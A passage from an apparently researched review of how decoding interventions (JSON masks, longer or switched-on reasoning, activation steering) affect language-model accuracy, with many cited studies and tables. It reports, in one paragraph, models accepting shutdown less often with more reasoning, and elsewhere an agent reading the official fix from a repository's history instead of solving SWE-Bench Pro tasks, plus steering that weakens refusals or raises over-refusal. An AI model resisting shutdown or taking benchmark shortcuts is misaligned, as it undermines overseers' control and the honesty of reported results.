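where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No Z is greater than 1, so the division can only leave the probability the same or raise it. In the earlier example, Boston stays at 40% and New York rises from 10% to 60%. Masking distorts the choice between them, but neither becomes less likely than it was without a mask. Under greedy decoding, a mask changes nothing if the unmasked output already fits the schema, which explains the identical scores in the table.

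### Where losses remained

Models often scored lower when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely first, even when both runs used masks. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% with JSON throughout and 75.8% with free reasoning first. Qwen3-8B showed a gap of half a point on GSM8K and did better with JSON throughout on Last Letter.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this gap to the prompt, and their explanation is convincing for some models. On a harder Last Letter test with eight names, SmolLM3-3B wrote readable JSON 97.6% of the time without a mask but got every answer wrong. When it could reason freely first, it got 14.4% right.

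For other models, the scoring makes it impossible to tell whether the mask affected reasoning. The scorer marked a reply wrong if it didn't match the expected format, even when the JSON was valid but wrapped in a Markdown code fence or preceded by free-form working. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K without a mask and 86.7% with one, but the parser could read only 0.2% of its unmasked replies, so the gain is weak evidence about its reasoning.

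Strict scoring could also hide a loss. On Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B's replies in the JSON arrangement averaged 192 tokens without a mask and 73 with one. The mask may have removed reasoning steps that the model would otherwise have written before its JSON, but the unmasked score was already zero, so the masked score could not be lower. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the reasoning is already fixed. Rescoring the unmasked replies leniently would show whether the mask caused a loss.

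A reasoning constraint caused a clearer drop. Forcing Qwen3.5-4B to begin with "Let's think step by step" lowered its AIME 2026 score from 62.2% to 55.6%, or about two fewer correct answers per run. Three other models gained 1 to 2.5 points under the same constraint.

Masks also do harm when they exclude the answer requested in the prompt. In a small test on film reviews, the prompt specified "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points on four models. A mask that allowed the requested labels left accuracy almost unchanged.

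### Other ablations of the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) likewise found that most of the loss came from the prompt, but masking added to it. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format by masking, with the same prompt, lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

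Their scorer accepted a correct answer whether or not the format was valid. On average across their prompts, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. This rise in valid outputs could well have appeared as a gain in accuracy under the strict rule Nguyen and colleagues used.

The mask in this study also covered the reasoning, and the grammars sometimes restricted what a model could write there. The XML grammar, for example, banned < and > inside the reasoning field, so a model couldn't use them to write an inequality. This might explain part of the loss in maths, though Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

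In a few cases, enforcing a format with a mask lowered scores far more than requesting it in the prompt. GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by an average of 2.7 points when the prompt requested XML and by 59.4 when a mask enforced it. The model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON, because its maths scores didn't fall when a mask enforced that format.

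*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite, that most of the loss comes from the mask. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, while requesting it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. The average effect of masking is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on a particular model.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested schema enforcement on taking customers' orders, a task closer to ordinary business use, and found small effects. The share of orders with the right meaning changed by −1.7 to +4.3 percentage points across four models. The only statistically significant change was a two-point gain for the smallest model, which got no orders right without the schema.

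### Control runs that isolate the mask

A difference from the baseline is a side effect of decoding only if the prompt, answer format, parser and token budget stay the same. Five runs separate the possible causes:

1. The model answers freely with an ordinary prompt.
2. The prompt asks, in prose, for everything the schema would require, such as known values and a checked solution.
3. The prompt gives the schema and asks for that format, without a mask.
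4. The prompt stays exactly the same, and a mask enforces the structure while accepting any text as the answer.
5. The mask also rules out impossible answers.

The effect of enforcing the format is the score in run 4 minus the score in run 3. Comparing run 4 with run 1, as many studies in effect do, also includes the losses from longer instructions and from writing in the format. Fan measured these losses for Claude Haiku 4.5 on hard maths problems without a grammar mask, so constrained decoding caused none of them. The model scored 88.7% with a simple prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt, a total loss of 36 points.

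Much of the loss in score came from the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of Haiku's JSON replies were cut off. At 8,192 tokens, only 2% were, and the score rose to 84.0%. The same increase barely helped GPT-4o mini, whose replies hadn't been cut off. A fair comparison therefore needs a limit that few replies reach in any run, and a count of those that do.

Very short answers need an extra control, because a mask that allows only a single label restricts the model's choice of tokens and also leaves it no room to explain. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) separates these effects by giving the same prompt to an unmasked model allowed 256 tokens, an unmasked model that must stop after one line, and a masked model. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of restricting the tokens.

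Field names and their order must also match. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that changing only the field names could substantially change accuracy on GSM8K.

Every run should go through the same parser, or ideally the same two, one strict and one lenient, to separate format failures from wrong answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced their rule-based maths scorer with a language model that checked whether answers were equivalent, the average loss on MATH500 shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6.

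With commercial models, the runs should also take place close together in time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with Fan's full JSON prompt at first but only 60% and 63% in later checks, while results with the other prompts were stable. He suspects a change on the provider's servers.

### What remains in dispute

The 2024 and 2026 studies disagree mainly about what caused the lower scores. Both tested Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. Tam and colleagues (2024) found that JSON mode scored 9.3 points lower than free text, and Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that masked JSON reasoning scored 6.0 points lower than free reasoning with a masked JSON answer. Tam and colleagues attributed the loss to the format restriction as a whole, while Nguyen and colleagues attributed it to the prompt and the place where the reasoning happens. The later study is better designed for judging the mask's effect, but its strict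 scoring could have missed a loss.

Format constraints may harm newer models less, though not consistently. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss from JSON on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with or without enforcement. But GPT-5.4 nano fell to 29.5% on a masked XML maths prompt, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same prompt. Some losses may also appear only on harder questions. In Fan's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME when asked for JSON, though a net loss of seven answers out of 133 could be chance.

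The choice of tasks leaves a larger gap. Nguyen and colleagues reran GSM8K and Last Letter but none of the classification tasks on which JSON had helped in 2024, so it isn't clear how much of the DDXPlus gain came from the prompt and how much from enforcement. There is even less evidence on open-ended writing. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format, without using a mask to enforce it. The request alone lowered writing scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points, and removing the markup before judging made little difference.

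## Experiments that lengthen reasoning or switch it on

Reasoning at length before answering helps models most with maths, code and other multi-step problems, so instruction following and factual recall are useful off-target tasks.

### Ways to change the reasoning

Experimenters use four main methods:

- A step-by-step prompt asks the model to reason before it answers.
- A thinking mode is a built-in switch. In Qwen3, the "off" setting places an empty reasoning block after the question, so the model goes straight to its answer.
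- A token budget or effort level, such as low, medium or high, tells the model how much to reason.
- Budget forcing adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop reasoning. A program can also end the reasoning early, as decoupled marginal sharpening does on AIME.

A step-by-step prompt changes the model's instructions, as a request for JSON does, so its effect doesn't come from decoding alone. The thinking switch is a cleaner test because it changes neither the weights nor the user's request, though it also adds a few tokens to the context.

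*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models can keep reasoning in the visible answer after reasoning is switched off. It therefore tests stricter versions of "off", such as forbidding any explanation or starting the reply with "The answer is". A comparison that uses the ordinary "off" setting as its baseline may understate the effects of reasoning.

According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), when a program forces a model to keep reasoning, accuracy first rises, then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive.

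### Instruction following

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with step-by-step prompts on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 requests whose constraints depend on one another. Step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. The table shows IFEval scores for six models, followed by their scores under four remedies.

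| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step by step | Worked examples | Self-reflection | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
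| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

The worked examples are corrected versions of typical failures. In self-reflection, the model reviews its first answer and may revise it. In the last two remedies, either the model or a separately trained classifier decides whether a request needs reasoning.

The classifier gave the most consistent improvement over step-by-step prompting, but for most models, including every Llama, it scored below the ordinary prompt on IFEval. Self-reflection beat the ordinary prompt on several models, but it gives the model a second attempt, which might have improved the direct answers too. Self-reflection also lowered ComplexBench scores for 10 of the 14 models.

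Li and colleagues read the outputs to see what went wrong. Some models focused on content and broke a simple rule, such as a word limit. Others added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English comment in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. Reasoning also helped in some cases, such as when a request required a rare letter to appear six times.

The researchers measured how much attention weight the model gave to the words stating each constraint. In most cases these weights were lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger where reasoning had hurt the answer. This fits the idea that reasoning draws the model away from the instructions, but it doesn't show that the lower weights caused the failures. Reasoning length didn't predict success.

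Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, changed only the thinking mode. Five Qwen3 and four Hunyuan models answered the 541 IFEval prompts with greedy decoding, and the scorer saw only the final answer. A prompt counted as passed if the answer met every constraint. These are some of the results:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
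|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.5 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | −1.3 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | −0.6 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | −2.2 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | +1.7 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | +3.3 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.5 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

The changes are much smaller than most of those from step-by-step prompting, and their direction depends on the model family. All five Qwen3 models scored lower, while three Hunyuan models scored higher and the fourth stayed level. Even the largest drop could be due to chance, since about 64 prompts went from pass to fail and 45 went from fail to pass. The drop across all five Qwen3 models is stronger evidence, although they answered the same prompts, so their results are not fully independent.

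The effect was clearer for particular kinds of constraints. Thinking helped with constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as a total word count or a number of highlighted sections. It hurt on constraints about exact form, where one wrong token means failure, such as writing without commas, using only lowercase letters or ending with a set phrase. Across the Qwen3 models, the pass rate rose by 5.3 points on planning constraints and fell by 8.5 points on exact-form constraints.

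Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split between the two groups partly results from the grouping itself. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because the groups were already set. On all four, planning rules gained 10.6 to 20.1 points and exact-form rules lost 5.3 to 9.6.

Longer answers explain much of the exact-form loss, since they contain more chances for error. When the comparison was limited to pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other, the loss fell from 8.5 points to 1.8. But only 43% of pairs qualified, and the excluded pairs included those in which thinking had changed the answer's length most. The 1.8 points are therefore a rough estimate of the loss that length doesn't explain.

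Senthil Kumar also copied internal activations from the mode that passed a constraint into the mode that failed it. These activations came from the model reading the prompt, before it wrote anything. At least one such copy repaired 52% of the exact-form failures caused by thinking, compared with 31% of the planning failures that occurred without thinking. Part of the exact-form loss may therefore come from how the model processes the prompt in thinking mode, rather than from the reasoning it then writes.

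The two studies disagree about some rules, such as putting the answer in quotation marks. Li and colleagues list this among the things that reasoning helps with, but thinking consistently lowered Qwen3's pass rate on it. Li and colleagues described patterns they noticed in individual answers, so the measured pass rates are better evidence of the typical effect.

Token limits can exaggerate these losses. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), Qwen3's thinking mode caused the steepest decline on IFEval, but the experiment kept a token limit chosen for answers without reasoning. The paper attributes most of its observed declines to models running out of tokens before answering.

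### Factual recall

Reasoning can't derive an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from the question, but it might help a model recall one. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested this on 14 reasoning models without search tools. They used questions from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, the last of which often requires combining several facts. Most models were allowed to say "I don't know", and the researchers counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

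Accuracy rarely rose steadily with more reasoning. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in correct answers. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES from low to medium effort, then nothing at high effort. Gemini 2.5 was an exception because its smallest budgets had cut off the reasoning before it was complete.

Wrong answers often became more common at higher reasoning effort. From low to high effort, they rose on SimpleQA by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because the models attempted more questions. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were on questions it had declined at low effort.

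Suppose a model attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 right and 20 wrong. With longer reasoning, it attempts 70 and gets 32 right and 38 wrong. Accuracy over all 100 questions rises by two points, but the number of wrong answers rises by 18. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show a small gain, which is why Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions.

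Higher reasoning effort can also reduce wrong answers. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA was 4.4 percentage points lower at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

Switching reasoning on had a very different effect from lengthening it. The table shows the same study's results with little or no reasoning and with a short amount.

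| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 |

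Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with a result from information theory. If nothing outside the model supplies new evidence, its output can't contain more information about the true answer than its weights do, however long it reasons. But a model may not use everything it knows when it answers directly, and the table suggests that GPT-5 doesn't.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined why reasoning helps. They switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B and tested the models on two sets of mostly simple factual questions. Reasoning raised all three models' chance of a correct answer on both sets, whether they had one attempt or up to 100.

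They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Even this raised accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation alone. The gain grew with the amount of filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then shrank, and it never matched the gain from real reasoning. Giving the model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning recovered most of the remaining benefit.

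Those recalled facts are also a source of errors. When the reasoning contained an invented fact, the final answer was more likely to be wrong. This is a correlation, and hard questions may cause both the invented facts and the wrong answers.

Turning on thinking can raise a model's overall accuracy while still making many correct answers wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes on TriviaQA. For the 8B model, thinking changed 11.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.2 points. The other four model sizes also had net gains, with 5.4% to 6.8% of answers changing from right to wrong. Two runs in the same mode can also differ, so thinking may not have caused all of these changes.

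Models trained to reason may benefit more from reasoning than models only prompted to work step by step. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that built-in thinking consistently helped Gemini and GPT-5 models recall facts. Step-by-step prompts let Gemma 3 models reach more facts but made their recall less reliable. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the training caused the difference.

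### Tasks built to expose a decline

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Models kept their high scores as they reasoned longer on the standard arithmetic tests GSM8K, ASDiv, MultiArith and GSM-IC (a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added). These four tests alone would have shown no side effect, so the researchers built new tasks.

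In one task, the model reads that "you have an apple and an orange", followed by up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or Python code, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In another, the model predicts a student's grade from details of the student's life. The third task consists of logic puzzles from an existing benchmark, each with many linked clues.

The researchers varied the length in two ways. In the controlled design, they asked for a set amount of reasoning or used the model's effort levels. In the natural design, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them from shortest to longest.

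On the counting task with mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect without extended reasoning and fell to between 85% and 90% with it, in both designs. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with these distractors. With Python distractors in the controlled design, Opus 4 fell to about 80%, while o3 improved with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural design.

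That last figure is weaker evidence of the effect of lengthening the reasoning. A model may write more when its reasoning goes wrong, so the mistake can be what makes the answer long. Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty but doesn't rule this out. The controlled design gives better evidence of what would happen if an operator raised the reasoning budget.

The reasoning text gave some clues about the errors, showing models consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, they often tried to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. On the grades task, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples to the prompt largely corrected this shift.

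Gema and colleagues also tested models on questions about AI safety. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 47% of its answers, down from 60%, while o3 did so in 76%, up from 72%. They singled out this test because its trend was clear. Most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy results.

Purpose-built tasks can show that a decline is possible, but not how often users will encounter one. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use by adding distracting text to existing benchmarks. Longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others without the added text, but less accurate on all of them with it. This study also ranked answers by their natural length, so it has the same weakness.

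Some standard tests do detect losses. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), switching thinking on lowered average scores on RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in very long texts. The score fell from 85.2 to 83.5 for the 4B model, from 89.1 to 84.4 for the 8B, from 94.6 to 90.1 for the 14B and from 93.7 to 91.0 for the 32B. The developers suggest that reasoning adds little to retrieval and may interfere with it. Testing only maths and general knowledge would have missed this loss.

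### Separately trained models

Researchers sometimes estimate the effect of reasoning by comparing a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly. The two usually differ in training as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoding. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval, and acknowledged that extra training could have contributed to the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.4 points lower with its thinking mode on than with it off.

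Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used other models to rate conversations in which a chatbot offers emotional support, on a scale from 1 to 10. A comparison of different models had suggested that reasoning made the replies worse. In a better comparison, they switched thinking on and off within each of 11 models, and none got significantly worse with it on. The pooled change was +0.17 (95% interval −0.17 to +0.57), and they withdrew the earlier claim.

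*PhantomBench* (2026), a test of hallucination, separates the two influences in a similar way. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but giving a model a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the rate. gpt-oss-20b even hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, in contrast to the 25-point rise in its wrong answers on SimpleQA. The two tests ask different kinds of questions, and in PhantomBench the model often ran past the token limit at medium and high effort.

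Turning reasoning on or off in the same model has had modest effects on open-ended writing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suppressed reasoning in models trained to produce it. Quality didn't change on general requests and fell by 4% on stories, but fell by 48% on news summaries.

Variety has to be measured separately from quality. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), thinking made Qwen3-8B's research ideas less varied, and a measure of their spread fell from 0.658 to 0.481. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that Qwen3's stories were somewhat more alike with thinking on, but concluded that reasoning has at most a mild effect, which depends on the model family.

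### Results on models from 2026

Losses still appear in newer models, but they are mostly small and limited to particular tasks. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests whether models make false statements about a described world. Extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what was directly observable from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about causes and consequences from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, and its errors about causes and consequences rose from 19.7% to 24.0%. The paper suggests that predicting what happens next gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps.

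*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking sometimes lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on tasks that require manipulating individual characters. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four of these tasks that were already nearly solved. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that raising the effort level on a test of word meanings changed GPT-5.5's score from 95.0% to 95.6% and Grok 4.3's from 93.1% to 92.9%. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points.

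*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that higher reasoning effort improved results on knowledge benchmarks, whereas Zhao and colleagues found flat accuracy on most older models. But higher accuracy alone wouldn't show whether wrong answers had also increased.

Longer multi-step tasks are closer to what effort settings are for, and here the strongest models generally improve. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents that analyse company data:

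| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | not offered |

All 65 runs that filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle, were from Qwen 3.8 Max. Longer reasoning fills the window sooner, so at least part of Qwen's drop may be due to running out of space rather than worse reasoning.

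Small average gains again hide changes in both directions on individual tasks. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that use a computer, Claude Opus 5 solved 33 tasks at high effort that it had failed at low effort, but failed 23 that it had solved. The difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 34 tasks and lost 12, a statistically significant difference.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' results on individual tasks across effort levels. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At the higher setting, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Each task ran only once per setting. On another benchmark, with four runs per task, such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance,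 so the three-task drop is not evidence that extra effort made the model worse.

More reasoning effort can also change how an agent gets its answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning had come from finding the official fix instead of solving the problem.

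## Broad measurement of activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's hidden activations, for example to make the model more honest, concise or cautious, whereas format rules and reasoning budgets change what the model may write or how much it writes.

### Making and adding a steering direction

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, follow the standard recipe:

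1. They write about 50 pairs of prompts for a behaviour such as conciseness. One prompt in each pair expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it.
2. They run the model on every prompt and record the hidden activations at one layer, at the prompt's last token.
3. They subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's, average these differences over all the pairs, and rescale the result to a length of one. This gives the steering direction, v.
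4. During generation, they add a multiple of v to the activations at that layer, for every token of the prompt and the answer.

The last step turns the activations h into

h + α · n · v

where n is the typical size of the activations at that layer and α is the intervention strength. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a negative α pushes it away from the behaviour.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 2) on concise prompts and (−1, −1) on long-winded ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). Adding 2v raises the first activation by 1.6 and the second by 1.2. If the second activation also affects whether the model refuses a request, steering for conciseness will change how often it refuses. Real layers have thousands of activations, but those activations also serve many more purposes.

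Researchers have measured these side effects more broadly than those of other decoding interventions, probably because directions are easy to make. A few dozen pairs of examples give a direction for almost any concept, so researchers can use the same code to steer towards hundreds of concepts and run the same tests on each. Safety is another motive, since earlier studies had found that steering towards harmless goals could weaken a model's refusals.

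Steering in this work mostly targets behaviours and concepts rather than correct answers, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how contrastive decoding or power sampling would affect trivia scores. The same experimental designs would still work for those methods.

Some steering does aim to improve accuracy. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered models to answer from a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They checked for side effects on questions where the document and the model's knowledge agreed. That check is sensible, but it can't detect worse performance on maths, writing or questions asked without a document.

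### Nineteen steering methods against a prompt

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test suite called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two only change the prompt, and two retrain the model. The targets were 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of example responses. Retraining the whole model took so many resources that they did it for only 20 concepts.

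SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answers express the target concept, three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples, and the remaining eleven measure side effects:

| Area | Side-effect metrics |
|---|---|
| Following requests and writing | Relevance to the request, fluency, IFEval |
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), the easiest level of MATH |
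| Safety and reliability | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones |

For each metric where a higher score is better, the side effect is

(baseline score − steered score) / range of the scale

Each result is the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts, divided by the range of the scale. The subtraction is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better, so a positive result always means a loss. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, the loss is 0.20. If MMLU accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, the loss is 0.05. The composite side effect is the unweighted average of all eleven results.

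No steering method expressed the concepts more clearly than the main prompting method without also causing a larger composite side effect. The closest competitor in the paper's discussion is A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token. On the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite loss of 0.12. On the 2B model, the gain was 1.20 points and the composite loss was 0.11.

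The next table covers 50 concepts on the 9B model, with each method at one fixed strength. It shows changes from the unsteered model in points on the 0-to-2 scales, with signs set so that a negative number is a loss. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept: English | Concept: other languages | Relevance: English | Relevance: other languages | Fluency: English | Fluency: other languages |
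|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | +1.08 | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| One fixed prompt template | +1.45 | +1.46 | −0.51 | −0.70 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | +1.42 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| HyperSteer | +1.25 | +1.32 | −0.44 | −0.82 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| ReFT-r1 | +1.24 | +1.24 | −0.91 | −1.27 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Difference of averages | +0.46 | +0.54 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
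| Random control | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, while ReFT-r1 learns a direction by training on the example responses. Steering with either method expressed the concepts far more clearly than steering with a simple difference of averages. The random control also takes a difference of averages, but shuffles the examples between the two groups first. It changed very little, so the losses from real directions aren't caused just by running the steering code.

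Some loss of relevance was built into the task, because the prompts instructed the model to mention the concept even if it didn't fit the question, and the training examples followed a similar rule. For example, an answer about sourdough that kept mentioning railway timetables would be what the experimenters wanted. But this can't explain most of A-PSR's composite loss of 0.12. The composite is an average of eleven metrics, and the relevance and fluency losses in the table would add only about 0.014 to its loss, so nearly all of it must come from the other nine.

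The composite also weights all eleven metrics equally, so a value of 0.12 could mean a 12-point loss on every test, or 66-point losses on two tests and none on the rest. To see whether the weights affected the comparison with prompting, Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of draws from a uniform distribution, no steering method beat the prompt on both concept expression and composite loss. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few metrics, this share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. An operator who cares about only one or two of these outcomes could therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt on both measures.

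Individual tests often ranked the methods differently, especially on the smaller model. The rankings agreed better on the 9B model, but even there the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A method chosen for its good MMLU score may therefore still make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

A judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored concept expression, relevance and fluency. In an earlier study that used the same judge and instructions, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as two people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57). Averaging over thousands of answers can reduce the effect of random disagreement, but not of a bias specific to steered answers. The other nine side-effect metrics don't rely on GPT-4o mini, although another model judged the refusals and harmful answers.

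### Larger losses in other languages

The training examples were all in English. In the other four languages, most methods still produced answers that expressed the concepts about as clearly, but the answers were less relevant to the request. On the 2B model, relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, and fluency fell more for 9. On the 9B model, relevance fell more than in English for 14 of 15 methods.

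These losses are measured against the unsteered model in the same language, so they don't just reflect weaker Korean or Italian. The simple difference of averages did especially badly on the 2B model, where its relevance loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and its fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. The prompt written for each concept lost only 0.11 points of relevance in English and 0.20 in the other languages.

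Tests in English alone would have shown the full benefit of that simple method but only about half of its harm. The same could happen with any intervention that developers tune and test in one language, though the steering results don't show how large the difference would be.

### Curves over intervention strength

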